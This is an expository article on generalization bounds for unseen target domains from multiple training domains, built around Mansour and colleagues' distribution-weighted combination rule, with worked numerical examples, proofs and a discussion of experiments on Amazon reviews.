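# Generalization bounds for unseen target domains from multiple training domains

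## Training on several domains and meeting a new one

Domain generalization is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources and then using it on data from a new one. Standard learning theory does not cover this case, because it assumes that training and test data come from the same probability distribution. Under that assumption, a model's training error approaches its true error as the data accumulate, and the theory gives the rate. Without it, the training error may bear no relation to the error on the new source. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how the new source differs from the training sources, and therefore on what one is willing to assume about that difference.

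A common example is predicting the rating of a product review from its text. Blitzer, Dredze and Pereira (2007), in *Biographies, Bollywood, Boom-boxes and Blenders*, observed that people express sentiment differently for different kinds of product, and that annotating texts for every kind is impractical. "Terrible" is negative in any review, but "well-written" is praise for a book and "reliable" is praise for a radio. Suppose a company has one good model for book reviews and another for reviews of kitchen goods, and now wants to rate travel reviews, for which it has no model or data. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh also used travel as an example of a subject with little or no information available in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, the 2008 paper that began the theory of this problem.

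### Domains, hypotheses and risk

A *domain* is a probability distribution over inputs together with the rule that labels them. For book reviews, the distribution makes some texts likely and others rare, and the labelling rule $f$ gives each text its rating. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes this meaning from the domain of a function in a footnote. It uses two labels, 0 and 1, and lets $f(x)$ take fractional values where the labelling is partly a matter of chance. *Algorithms and Theory for Multiple-Source Adaptation* (Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang, 2018) instead describes a domain as a single joint distribution $D(x,y)$, the probability of drawing the text $x$ with label $y$. For two labels, the descriptions carry the same information, and the joint form shortens the derivation below.

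A *hypothesis* $h$ is a candidate model, a function from inputs to predictions. A *loss function* $L$ puts a number on each mistake, for instance the absolute difference $|h(x)-y|$. The *risk* of $h$ on a domain $D$ is its expected loss there:

$$R_D(h)=\sum_{x,y} D(x,y)\,L(h(x),y).$$

When labels and predictions are all 0 or 1 and the loss is their absolute difference, the risk is the error rate. A *source domain* is one from which the learner has training data or a trained model, and the *target domain* is the one where the model is used. The target is *unseen* if the learner had no data from it in training.

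The *support* of a domain is the set of inputs to which it gives positive probability. A text about a missed airport transfer is either outside the support of kitchen reviews or so improbable there that no sample would contain it. A model's performance on kitchen reviews is therefore not direct evidence of how it will handle that text.

Much of the theory also assumes a *common labelling rule*, meaning that an input has the same label in every domain. Researchers call this assumption covariate shift because only the distribution of inputs changes. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a picture of a dog, which shows a dog whether it comes from one person's album or from a large database. The assumption is less reliable for text, since "It put me to sleep" is a complaint about a novel but praise for a hotel bed. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) describes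 a more systematic failure, which arises when the label causes the input. For example, if an illness that causes coughing becomes more common, it still produces coughs in the same way, but someone with a cough is now more likely to have it, so the probability of the label given the input has changed.

### Adaptation and generalization

In *domain adaptation* the learner gets some data from the target, typically a large unlabelled sample and perhaps a few labelled examples. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter trained on one group's mail and then passed to a new user. Her incoming messages are available at once, without labels, and she later marks a few of them as spam. In *domain generalization* the learner gets no data from the target before the model goes into use. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), distinguishes the two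 settings in this way. Domain generalization is harder, but some applications need it. For example, *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Distribution Matching*, by Albuquerque, Monteiro and colleagues (2019), points out that a speech recognition service cannot retrain on every new speaker.

A domain adaptation bound can contain a distance between source and target, which the learner can estimate from unlabelled samples of both. A domain generalization bound may contain the same distance, but nobody can compute it before seeing the target domain, so one has to assume that it is small.

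Mansour and colleagues and Hoffman and colleagues both call their problem "multiple-source adaptation", but by the definitions above it is generalization, because in their main results the only information about the target is that it is some mixture of the sources. The learner also has no raw source data, which may be private or, as with old speech recordings, may no longer exist. It has only a trained model for each source and a description of that source's inputs.

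### The risk on a mixture

Take sources $D_1,\dots,D_k$ and weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_k$ that are non-negative and sum to 1. Their *mixture* is the domain

$$D_\lambda(x,y)=\sum_{i}\lambda_i D_i(x,y).$$

Sampling from a mixture of the sources means picking source $i$ with probability $\lambda_i$ and then drawing an example from that source. For instance, a shop's review feed that is three-quarters book reviews and one-quarter kitchen reviews is a mixture of those two domains. The set of all mixtures is the *convex hull* of the sources. Its members are distributions rather than individual inputs, so each item in the feed is still an ordinary book or kitchen review, not a blend of the two.

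The hull also allows at most one direction of variation per source, however many dimensions the inputs have, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* notes. With two sources, the hull is a line segment in a space with one dimension for every possible labelled text, and the distribution of travel reviews is very unlikely to lie on it.

Now fix one hypothesis $h$ and compute its risk on a mixture:

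$$R_{D_\lambda}(h)=\sum_{x,y}\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i D_i(x,y)\Big)L(h(x),y)=\sum_i\lambda_i\sum_{x,y}D_i(x,y)\,L(h(x),y)=\sum_i\lambda_i R_{D_i}(h).$$

The middle step only changes the order of the sums, which works because the loss of $h$ at $(x,y)$ does not depend on the source that produced the example. So the risk on a mixture is the same mixture of the source risks. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and therefore

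$$R_{D_\lambda}(h)\le\max_i R_{D_i}(h)\quad\text{for every }\lambda.$$

Suppose a model errs on 8% of book reviews and 12% of kitchen reviews. It then errs on 9% of a feed that is three-quarters book reviews and one-quarter kitchen reviews, and its error rate on any mixture of the two is at most 12%. The worst risk over the convex hull of the sources equals the worst source risk, because a mixture's risk is a weighted average of the source risks and each source is itself a mixture with all the weight on that source.

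An early experiment by Mansour and colleagues happens to illustrate the identity. They trained one model on book reviews and another on kitchen reviews, then tested both on sets of 600 reviews, raising the share of book reviews from 10% to 100%. Each model's squared error changed linearly with that share, from its value on one domain to its value on the other.

The conclusion about the worst source even survives for some quantities that do not average so neatly. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, prove it for *regret*, the squared-error risk of $h$ minus the lowest such risk that any hypothesis in the class achieves on the same domain. The subtracted term satisfies

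$$\inf_g\sum_i\lambda_iR_{D_i}(g)\;\ge\;\sum_i\lambda_i\inf_gR_{D_i}(g),$$

since on the left one $g$ has to serve every source, while on the right each source may have its own. Subtracting something larger leaves something smaller, so the regret on a mixture is at most the mixture of the regrets, and again no mixture is worse than the worst source.

The identity applies only to a single hypothesis. The company with a good model for books and a good model for kitchen goods does not yet have one model that is good on both. If its book model is poor on kitchen reviews, that model's worst source risk is high and the bound is of little use. The company has to combine the two models, for instance with a distribution-weighted combination, which weights each model at each input by how probable that input is in the model's own domain.

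The identity also requires the *joint* distribution of inputs and labels, not just the distribution of inputs, to be a mixture of the sources. Suppose the new shop's feed is again three-quarters book texts and one-quarter kitchen texts, but this shop uses 1 for its best rating and 5 for its worst. The texts are still a mixture of the source texts, but their labels no longer match, so a model that was perfect on both sources now gets nearly every rating wrong.

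A common labelling rule removes the problem. Write $q(y\mid x)$ for the probability of label $y$ given input $x$. If $q$ is the same everywhere, then $D_i(x,y)=D_i(x)\,q(y\mid x)$ for every source, and any target that mixes the inputs and keeps $q$ mixes the joint distributions as well. If the sources have different rules $q_i$, the labels in a true mixture follow

$$q_\lambda(y\mid x)=\frac{\sum_i\lambda_iD_i(x)\,q_i(y\mid x)}{\sum_i\lambda_iD_i(x)},$$

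an average that leans, at each input, towards whichever source contributes more of that input to the mixture. A target that labels its inputs in any other way has left the hull, even if its texts look entirely familiar.

Hoffman and colleagues consider source models that each have loss at most $\epsilon$ on their own domain. They show that when the target is a mixture of the sources' joint distributions, a suitable combination of the models has loss at most $\epsilon$ plus an arbitrarily small amount on the target. When only the target's input distribution is a mixture of the sources', $\epsilon$ is replaced by a quantity that also depends on how far the target's label probabilities are, on average, from those of each source. This quantity equals $\epsilon$ when the target and sources have the same label probabilities.

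### A running example

A case with three possible inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$, can be worked out by hand. In every domain, the true labels of $a$ and $b$ are $f(a)=1$ and $f(b)=0$. Source $D_1$ gives $a$ with probability 0.9 and $b$ with probability 0.1. Source $D_2$ gives $a$ with probability 0.1 and $b$ with probability 0.9. Neither source gives $c$. For instance, $a$ could be a phrase typical of book reviews, $b$ one typical of kitchen reviews, and $c$ one that only travellers write. The example is a less extreme version of a two-point case from Mansour and colleagues, in which each source produces only one input.

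The model paired with $D_1$ is $h_1$, which always outputs 1, and the model paired with $D_2$ is $h_2$, which always outputs 0. On $D_1$, $h_1$ is wrong only on $b$, so its risk under absolute loss is 0.1. By symmetry, the risk of $h_2$ on $D_2$ is also 0.1. Each model has a risk of 0.9 on the other model's domain.

Give $D_1$ the weight $\lambda$ and $D_2$ the weight $1-\lambda$. The mixture produces $a$ with probability

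$$0.9\lambda+0.1(1-\lambda)=0.1+0.8\lambda,$$

which runs from 0.1 to 0.9 as $\lambda$ runs from 0 to 1. Those are the targets in the hull: $a$ with some probability between 0.1 and 0.9, $b$ with the rest, $c$ never.

| Target | Position | Risk of $h_1$ | Risk of $h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $D_1$ | in the hull, $\lambda=1$ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $a$ and $b$ equally often | in the hull, $\lambda=1/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
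| $D_2$ | in the hull, $\lambda=0$ | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| $a$ only | outside the hull, on known inputs | 0 | 1 |
| $c$ only | outside the hull, on a new input | 0 or 1, depending on $f(c)$ | 1 or 0, depending on $f(c)$ |

The target that produces only $a$ would need $0.1+0.8\lambda=1$, hence $\lambda=9/8$ and a weight of $-1/8$ on $D_2$. This is an *affine combination*, in which the weights still add up to 1 but one of them is negative, so the result lies beyond the end of the segment. On this target the risk of $h_2$ is 1, above the 0.9 of its worst source, so the inequality for mixtures no longer holds. The risk of $h_1$, however, drops to zero. A model's risk need not rise outside the hull, but the inequality no longer guarantees that it stays at or below the risk on the worst source.

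The hypothesis that predicts 1 on $a$ and 0 on $b$ is better than either. Its risk is zero on both sources, on every mixture of them, and on the target that contains only $a$. The zero risk on that target follows from the common labelling rule and the presence of $a$ in both sources, not from the mixture identity. The same reasoning does not extend to $c$, because the sources are compatible with either label for it.

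### What a theorem can promise

No theorem covers every possible target domain because, as Albuquerque and colleagues remark, for any fixed hypothesis one can define a domain on which its risk is high. Each guarantee therefore restricts which targets it covers.

The strictest restriction allows only targets that are mixtures of the sources. Under it, a single hypothesis, chosen without knowing the mixture weights $\lambda$, has small risk for every $\lambda$. In the running example, one rule does well for every frequency of $a$ from 0.1 to 0.9, which neither $h_1$ nor $h_2$ does.

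Other results allow targets near a mixture of the training domains, with a bound that grows with the distance from the mixture. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) compares probabilities input by input, while Albuquerque and colleagues measure how well classifiers of a chosen class can tell two domains apart. The target with $a$ alone gives $a$ 10/9 of its probability under $D_1$ and gives no other input more probability than $D_1$ does. A hypothesis's risk on this target is therefore at most 10/9 of its risk on $D_1$, and $h_2$ reaches that limit, with a risk of 0.9 on $D_1$ and 1 on the target. For the target with $c$ alone, the corresponding ratio is infinite, so the bound places no limit on the risk.

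Another approach places no restriction on where the target lies and assumes that the sources and the target are all drawn from a *meta-distribution*, a probability distribution over domains. Some theorems of this type, which Wang and colleagues review, concern the average risk over new domains. *Rural Readiness* (2026) instead bounds the probability that the chosen hypothesis has an error above a tolerance on a newly drawn domain. Either guarantee can hold even if the model fails completely on a particular target. For example, if one draw in a hundred is "$c$ only", a wrong answer on $c$ adds only 0.01 to the average. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (2026) argues that theories built on a meta-distribution ignore the geometry of the space of domains and so do not explain why a new domain is harder than a new example. A simpler difficulty,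 raised in the title of *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025), is that the domains themselves form a sample, so a company with reviews of books and kitchen goods has a sample of two, however many thousand reviews it has collected for each.

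## Combining source models in proportion to their input densities

The mixture identity applies to a single hypothesis, so the company must first combine its book model and its kitchen model into one. Mansour and colleagues (2008) consider $k$ sources. For each source, the learner has the input distribution $D_i(x)$ and a hypothesis $h_i$ whose risk on that source is at most $\epsilon$. They assume a common labelling rule $f$ and a target $D_\lambda$ that mixes the sources with unknown weights. The learner must combine $h_1,\dots,h_k$ into one hypothesis with low risk on that target.

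The loss function must be continuous, symmetric, bounded between 0 and some constant $M$, and convex in the prediction. Convexity means that the loss of a weighted average of predictions is at most the same weighted average of their losses. When predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1, the absolute loss meets all these conditions with $M=1$. A combined model will often output a fraction even if the source models output only 0 and 1. When the true label is 0 or 1, the absolute loss of an output of 0.9 equals the error probability of a model that outputs 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise.

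### Why fixed averages fail

An obvious way to combine models is to average their outputs with fixed weights. Mansour and colleagues show that this can fail badly with only two inputs. One source produces only $a$, whose label is 1, and its model always outputs 1. The other source produces only $b$, whose label is 0, and its model always outputs 0. Neither model ever errs on its own source, so $\epsilon=0$. An average with weight $w$ on the model for $a$ outputs $w$ on both inputs. On a target that produces $a$ and $b$ equally often, its risk is

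$$\tfrac12(1-w)+\tfrac12w=\tfrac12$$

for every $w$. Even a learner who knows that the target is the equal mixture cannot find a better average.

The same happens in the running example. The average $wh_1+(1-w)h_2$ outputs $w$ everywhere, so its risk is $0.9-0.8w$ on $D_1$ and $0.1+0.8w$ on $D_2$. These risks sum to 1, so one is at least 0.5, although each model has a risk of only 0.1 on its own source. On the equal mixture, the risk is 0.5 for any $w$. Rounding the output to 0 or 1 does not help, because the output is still constant.

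The failure also occurs under losses other than the absolute loss. Hoffman and colleagues prove that under squared loss the risk in the two-point case is at least 1/4. For cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true label, they take $k$ sources, each with a single input and its own label, and $k$ models, each of which assigns probability 1 to the right label on its own source. An average with weights $w_1,\dots,w_k$ gives the true label on source $i$ only the probability $w_i$, so its loss there is $-\log w_i$. The smallest weight is at most $1/k$, so the loss on some source is at least $\log k$, which grows with the number of sources.

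### Weights that depend on the input

A fixed average gives the kitchen model as much influence on a phrase typical of book reviews as on a phrase typical of kitchen reviews. The distribution-weighted combination of Mansour and colleagues corrects this. It has one parameter $z_i$ per source, with the $z_i$ non-negative and summing to 1, and it predicts

$$h_z(x)=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{z_iD_i(x)}{\sum_jz_jD_j(x)}\,h_i(x).$$

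The fraction is the weight of model $i$ at the input $x$. If we pick source $i$ with probability $z_i$ and draw $x$ from it, then by Bayes' rule the fraction is also the probability, given $x$, that the input came from source $i$. Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2020) base their version of the combination rule on this interpretation in *A Discriminative Technique for Multiple-Source Adaptation*.

In the running example with $z=(1/2,1/2)$, the weight of $h_1$ is $0.9/(0.9+0.1)=0.9$ at $a$ and 0.1 at $b$. Since $h_1$ always outputs 1 and $h_2$ always outputs 0, the combined model outputs 0.9 at $a$ and 0.1 at $b$. It is off by 0.1 at each input, so its risk is 0.1 however often $a$ occurs in the target domain.

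| Predictor | Output at $a$ | Output at $b$ | Risk on $D_1$ | Risk on the equal mixture | Risk on $D_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fixed average, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fixed average, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Distribution-weighted, $z=(1/2,1/2)$ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

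At the input $c$ the denominator is zero and the formula gives no prediction, which does not matter on a mixture of the sources.

### When the mixture weights are known

Suppose first that the learner knows $\lambda$ and sets $z=\lambda$. The denominator of the rule is then $D_\lambda(x)$, the probability of $x$ under the target, and it cancels when one computes the risk:

$$\begin{aligned}R_{D_\lambda}(h_\lambda)&=\sum_xD_\lambda(x)\,L\Big(\sum_i\frac{\lambda_iD_i(x)}{D_\lambda(x)}h_i(x),\,f(x)\Big)\\&\le\sum_x\sum_i\lambda_iD_i(x)\,L(h_i(x),f(x))=\sum_i\lambda_iR_{D_i}(h_i)\le\epsilon.\end{aligned}$$

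The inequality between the two lines follows from convexity. So the combined model does at least as well on the mixture as a system that receives each input with a source label and applies that source's model.

The rule also has the same form as the best possible predictor for a known mixture. In language modelling, the input is the beginning of a text and the label is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For this setting, *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025) proves that the predictor with the lowest loss on a known mixture of text sources is a weighted combination of the best predictors for the separate sources. In general, the weights vary with the beginning of the text, but they reduce to the fixed weights $\lambda_i$ if every source has the same distribution of beginnings, because the input then contains no information about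 its source.

The bound holds only for the mixture that matches $z$. In the running example, let $z=(3/4,1/4)$. The rule then errs by about 0.036 at $a$ and by 0.25 at $b$. Its risk is exactly 0.1 on the mixture with weights 3/4 and 1/4, as the theorem requires, and only 0.057 on $D_1$. On $D_2$, however, its risk is 0.229, more than twice $\epsilon$. A learner who does not know $\lambda$ therefore needs some way to choose $z$.

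### Equal weights when the mixture is unknown

With no information about the target, the natural choice is $z_i=1/k$ for every source. Mansour and colleagues state that the risk of this rule is at most $k\epsilon$ on every mixture. They omit the proof, but a more general theorem in their later paper on the Rényi divergence supplies it. Since no $\lambda_i$ exceeds 1, every mixture satisfies $D_\lambda(x)\le\sum_jD_j(x)$. Writing $h_u$ for the equal-weight rule and using convexity again,

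$$R_{D_\lambda}(h_u)\le\sum_x\sum_iD_i(x)\,\frac{D_\lambda(x)}{\sum_jD_j(x)}\,L(h_i(x),f(x))\le\sum_iR_{D_i}(h_i)\le k\epsilon.$$

The same theorem of Mansour and colleagues shows that a simpler rule also has risk at most $k\epsilon$ on every mixture. For each input, this rule uses the model whose source assigns that input the highest probability. In the running example, it uses $h_1$ at $a$ and $h_2$ at $b$ and makes no mistakes.

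A factor of $k$ may look like the result of a careless proof, but equal weights really can lose this much. Take $\epsilon=0.1$ and let $D_1$ produce only $a$, while $D_2$ produces $a$ with probability 0.1 and $b$ with probability 0.9. The labels are again $f(a)=1$ and $f(b)=0$. The model $h_1$ outputs 0.9 at $a$, an error of 0.1. The model $h_2$ outputs 0 on both inputs, so it errs by 1 at $a$ and by 0 at $b$. Both models have a risk of 0.1 on their own source. With equal weights, $h_1$ has weight $1/1.1$ at $a$ and $h_2$ has weight $0.1/1.1$, so the combined loss at $a$ is

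$$\frac{1\times0.1+0.1\times1}{1.1}\approx0.18.$$

That is also the risk on $D_1$, which produces only $a$. The rule gives $h_2$ some weight at $a$ because $a$ could have come from $D_2$, but $h_2$ is always wrong about $a$. With $z=(0.99,0.01)$, the weight of $h_2$ at $a$ falls to about 0.001 and the risk on $D_1$ to about 0.10. Performance on $D_2$ does not suffer, because only $D_2$ produces $b$, so $h_2$ still alone determines the prediction at $b$.

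A slightly different case reaches the value that Mansour and colleagues give for two sources, $2\epsilon-\epsilon^2$, which is 0.19 here. Let $D_1$ produce $a$ with probability 0.9 and another input $d$ with probability 0.1, and let $h_1$ be right at $a$ and wrong by 1 at $d$. $D_2$ and $h_2$ are unchanged. The equal-weight rule errs by 0.1 at $a$ and by 1 at $d$, so its expected error on $D_1$ is $0.9 \cdot 0.1 + 0.1 \cdot 1 = 0.19$.

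With more sources, the loss can grow almost in proportion to their number. Suppose $D_1$ produces only $a$, where $h_1$ outputs $1-\epsilon$ instead of 1. Each of the other $k-1$ sources produces $a$ with probability $\epsilon$, and its model outputs 0 there but is correct on all other inputs from that source. Each model has risk $\epsilon$ on its own source, but the equal-weight rule has risk $k\epsilon/(1+(k-1)\epsilon)$ on $D_1$. For ten sources and $\epsilon=0.01$, that is 0.092, more than nine times the risk of any source model on its own source.

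### One rule for every mixture

The main theorem of Mansour and colleagues removes the factor of $k$. For any labelling function $f$ and any $\delta>0$, there is a single choice of $z$ for which a slightly modified distribution-weighted combination has risk at most $\epsilon+\delta$ on every mixture of the sources.

Mansour and colleagues first prove a weaker result by treating the problem as a game in which an adversary picks a source, the learner picks a value of $z$, and the learner's loss is the risk of $h_z$ on that source. If the adversary picks source $i$ with probability $\mu_i$, the learner can choose $z=\mu$ and have expected risk at most $\epsilon$, by the bound for known mixtures. The minimax theorem allows the players to exchange the order of their moves. After replacing the infinitely many values of $z$ with a fine grid, Mansour and colleagues conclude that the learner can choose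 randomly among several rules $h_z$ and have expected risk at most $\epsilon+\delta$ on every source. Since the loss is convex, averaging the outputs of those rules does at least as well as choosing among them at random.

The result is an average of many distribution-weighted combinations. A single combination would be simpler, and averaging the values of $z$ instead of the outputs would produce one. But $z$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the rule, and the risk is not convex in $z$, so the game argument does not apply. Mansour and colleagues use a fixed-point theorem instead.

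**Smoothing.** The argument needs the risk to change continuously with $z$, and it may fail to do so where the denominator vanishes. In the example with $z=(0.99,0.01)$, one might try to go all the way to $z=(1,0)$, but then the denominator at $b$ is zero and the rule has no prediction there, although $D_2$ produces $b$ nine times out of ten. Mansour and colleagues therefore add a small multiple $\eta$ of the uniform distribution $U$ over all inputs:

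$$h_z^\eta(x)=\sum_i\frac{z_iD_i(x)+\eta\,U(x)/k}{\sum_jz_jD_j(x)+\eta\,U(x)}\,h_i(x).$$

The denominator is now always positive. The addition changes almost nothing for inputs whose probability under the sources is much larger than $\eta U(x)$. If an input has zero probability under every source, the rule outputs the plain average of the models, which is 1/2 at $c$ in the running example.

**A map that shifts weight towards high-risk sources.** Write $R_i(z)$ for the risk of $h_z^\eta$ on source $i$, and let $\eta'$ be another small positive number. Define a new set of weights by

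$$\phi_i(z)=\frac{z_iR_i(z)+\eta'/k}{\sum_jz_jR_j(z)+\eta'}.$$

The new weights are positive and sum to 1, so $\phi$ turns one admissible $z$ into another. Apart from the small terms in $\eta'$, it multiplies the weight of each source by the ratio of that source's risk to the average risk. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it is. The possible values of $z$ form such a set, so some $z$ satisfies $\phi(z)=z$. None of its weights is zero, because $\eta'$ is positive, and dividing the equation for source $i$ by $z_i$ gives

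$$R_i(z)=\gamma+\eta'-\frac{\eta'}{kz_i}\le\gamma+\eta',\qquad\text{where }\gamma=\sum_jz_jR_j(z).$$

So no source has a risk more than $\eta'$ above the weighted average $\gamma$. Mansour and colleagues describe the risks at this point as all nearly equal, which is true of the sources with substantial weight. But a source with a very small $z_i$ can have a much lower risk. In the example with $\epsilon=0.1$, if we ignore the smoothing, $(0.99,0.01)$ is the fixed point for $\eta'\approx0.0018$, and the combined model has a risk of about 0.10 on $D_1$ and 0.01 on $D_2$. No $z$ makes these two risks equal, because the combined model errs only at $a$, which is a tenth as likely under $D_2$ as under $D_1$. The theorem uses only the upper limit on the risks.

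**Why the average is small.** Nothing so far depends on the form of the distribution-weighted rule. The same map applied to fixed averages also has a fixed point, and in the running example it is $w=1/2$, where the risks on both sources equal 0.5. What remains is to show that $\gamma$ is small. By the mixture identity, $\gamma$ is the risk of $h_z^\eta$ on the mixture $D_z$, the one whose weights are $z$ itself. On that mixture the rule has exactly the matching weights, and the convexity argument for known mixtures applies, with a little extra for the smoothing:

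$$\gamma=R_{D_z}(h_z^\eta)\le\sum_x\sum_i\Big(z_iD_i(x)+\frac{\eta\,U(x)}{k}\Big)L(h_i(x),f(x))\le\epsilon+\eta M.$$

Any other mixture $D_\lambda$ has risk $\sum_i\lambda_iR_i(z)$, which is at most $\gamma+\eta'$ and hence at most $\epsilon+\eta M+\eta'$. Setting $\eta=\delta/(2M)$ and $\eta'=\delta/2$ gives $\epsilon+\delta$.

In this argument, the learner uses the rule that is right for one mixture, $D_z$, without identifying the target's weights. $D_z$ is chosen so that the rule's risk on each source is not noticeably higher than its risk on $D_z$. In the running example, $D_z$ weights the sources equally, which is why equal weights gave a risk of 0.1 on every target in the hull.

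### When the labelling function is not known

The fixed point depends on $f$ because the risks $R_i(z)$ do. The learner does not know $f$, only that each $h_i$ has risk at most $\epsilon$ on its source. Mansour and colleagues call a labelling function consistent if it satisfies this condition for all $k$ sources, and look for one rule that works for every consistent function.

Suppose that the learner picks some consistent $f$, finds the fixed point for it, and the true function turns out to be another consistent one, $f'$. If the loss obeys the triangle inequality, the damage is limited. Write $L_{D_\lambda}(g,g')$ for the expected loss between two functions on the target. The rule $h_\lambda$ for the known mixture has risk at most $\epsilon$ under any consistent labelling function, because its proof uses nothing else about $f$. Therefore

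$$L_{D_\lambda}(f,f')\le L_{D_\lambda}(f,h_\lambda)+L_{D_\lambda}(h_\lambda,f')\le2\epsilon.$$

The learner cannot compute $h_\lambda$ without knowing $\lambda$, but the inequality requires only that $h_\lambda$ exists. Two consistent functions are therefore at most $2\epsilon$ apart on any mixture, so a rule with risk $\epsilon+\delta$ under $f$ has risk at most $3\epsilon+\delta$ under $f'$. Mansour and colleagues tried to prove a bound close to $\epsilon$ for this case but could not.

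The equal-weight rule does not use $f$, so its bound of $k\epsilon$ also holds for every consistent function. With two sources, this bound is $2\epsilon$, better than the fixed-point rule's $3\epsilon$. With three sources, the two bounds are practically equal. The fixed-point rule has the better guarantee only with four or more sources, unless the learner has some information about the labels.

The amount of uncertainty about $f$ depends on the case. In the running example, both models have risk at most 0.1 on their own sources only if $f(a)=1$ and $f(b)=0$, so not knowing $f$ in advance makes no difference.

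### What the theorem assumes

The rule needs the exact probability of every input under every source. Mansour and colleagues later bounded how much using estimates can raise the risk, based on how far each estimate is from the true distribution. In the running example, if the learner's estimates gave $a$ and $b$ a probability of 1/2 under both sources, the equal-weight rule would become a fixed average again, with a risk of 0.5. If the learner confused the two sources, the rule would use mainly the wrong model at each input, and its risk would be 0.9 on every mixture. Cortes and colleagues point out that estimating densities well is difficult and generally takes a lot of data. They avoid part of the difficulty by estimating the probability that an input came from each source, which is all the rule actually requires.

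The theorem also relies on a convex loss. If the company needs an answer of 0 or 1, it can answer 1 with probability equal to the combined output, and its expected error rate is then the absolute loss that the theorem bounds. It can instead round the output. A rounded answer is wrong only if the original output was off by at least 1/2, so rounding at most doubles the risk. In the running example, it reduces the risk from 0.1 to 0.

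The bound $M$ on the loss is less restrictive than it looks, because it appears only in the term $\eta M$, and the learner can make $\eta$ small. In *Multiple-Source Adaptation for Regression Problems*, Hoffman, Mohri and Zhang (2017) require only that the source models have finite average loss on uniformly distributed inputs. Some such condition is still necessary for the cross-entropy loss, which is infinite if a model gives the true label zero probability.

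Assuming one labelling function for all domains is stronger, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt it for text. Mansour and colleagues also consider the case where each source $i$ has its own function $f_i$ and each $h_i$ is accurate with respect to $f_i$. If every $f_i$ has an expected loss of at most $\delta'$ on the target distribution, measured against the target's labelling function, then the rule for a known mixture has risk at most $\epsilon+k\delta'$. The book model's predictions for "It put me to sleep" therefore do little harm if the target contains few such sentences, but the penalty again grows with the number of sources.

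The largest gap in the result is that it gives no way to find the weights. Brouwer's theorem guarantees only that a fixed point exists, and applying $\phi$ repeatedly is not guaranteed to converge to one. Even to compute $\phi$ once, the learner needs the risk of the combined model on each source, which requires labelled examples or the function $f$ itself. In the setting of Mansour and colleagues, the learner has neither. Hoffman and colleagues later gave an algorithm that finds the weights using a small labelled sample from each source.

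### The experiment with Amazon reviews

Mansour and colleagues tested the rule on Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen goods, with 2,000 reviews from each domain. For each domain, they trained a regression model to predict a review's rating, from 1 to 5, based on which of about 4,000 common words the review contained. They measured the squared error of the predictions. For the input probabilities, they used a unigram language model for each domain, which scores a text by the frequencies of its words and ignores their order.

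For the first test, they set aside 150 reviews from each domain and trained on the other 1,850. All four source models did poorly on the combined 600 test reviews. The distribution-weighted combination did at least as well as the weakest source model did on its own domain, as the bound predicts, and clearly beat a fixed average. The results hardly varied across 20 repetitions with different random splits. The distribution-weighted combination also had a lower error than either source model and the fixed average in the tests with changing proportions of book and kitchen reviews, and in matching tests with DVD and electronics reviews.

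Encouragingly, such crude estimates of the input probabilities were good enough. But Mansour and colleagues set $z$ to the test set's true proportions in all these tests, so the results apply to the theorem for known mixtures, not to the main one. Hoffman and colleagues left this version of the rule out of their comparison because "it is not a real solution". This criticism applies less to the test on all four domains, where the true proportions were equal and a learner who knew nothing about the target could have chosen the same weights. It applies fully to the tests with changing proportions, where the rule used a different $z$ for each target, whereas under the theorem a single $z$ works for all of them.

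### Routing and generative models

Interest in the problem has returned with the spread of specialized language models. *Principled Model Routing for Unknown Mixtures of Source Domains* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice among such models as a multiple-source problem. It proposes an algorithm that sends each input to one of the models, with a guarantee for any mixture of the sources.

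In *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models*, Cortes, Mohri and Zhong (2026) study models that give a text $x$ a probability $\pi_i(x)$ instead of a label. They measure error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between a text's true probability and the model's. Each $\pi_i$ has a divergence of $\epsilon_i$ from its own source. If the learner knows $\lambda$, a fixed average is now good enough, since the divergence of $\sum_i\lambda_i\pi_i$ from the mixture is at most $\sum_i\lambda_i\epsilon_i$. The fixed average works because each $\pi_i$ is itself a density. When the averaged model predicts the next word of a text, it automatically weights each source model by the probability that this model gave to the text so far.

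For an unknown mixture, they prove a limit on fixed weights when no text belongs to two sources. On the texts of source $i$, the average with weights $w_i$ equals $w_i\pi_i$, so its divergence there is $\epsilon_i-\log w_i$. If this is at most $\beta$ for every source, then $w_i\ge e^{\epsilon_i-\beta}$, and because the weights sum to 1,

$$\beta\ge\log\sum_ie^{\epsilon_i}.$$

With $k$ perfect models the limit is $\log k$, the same as for fixed averages under cross-entropy. To get past this limit, Cortes and colleagues propose weights that depend on the input. They use Kakutani's theorem, an extension of Brouwer's, to prove that suitable weights exist, but their proof, like the 2008 one, does not construct them. Their upper bound is $\log\sum_ie^{\epsilon_i}$ minus one term for the overlap between the models and another for the diversity of the target mixture.

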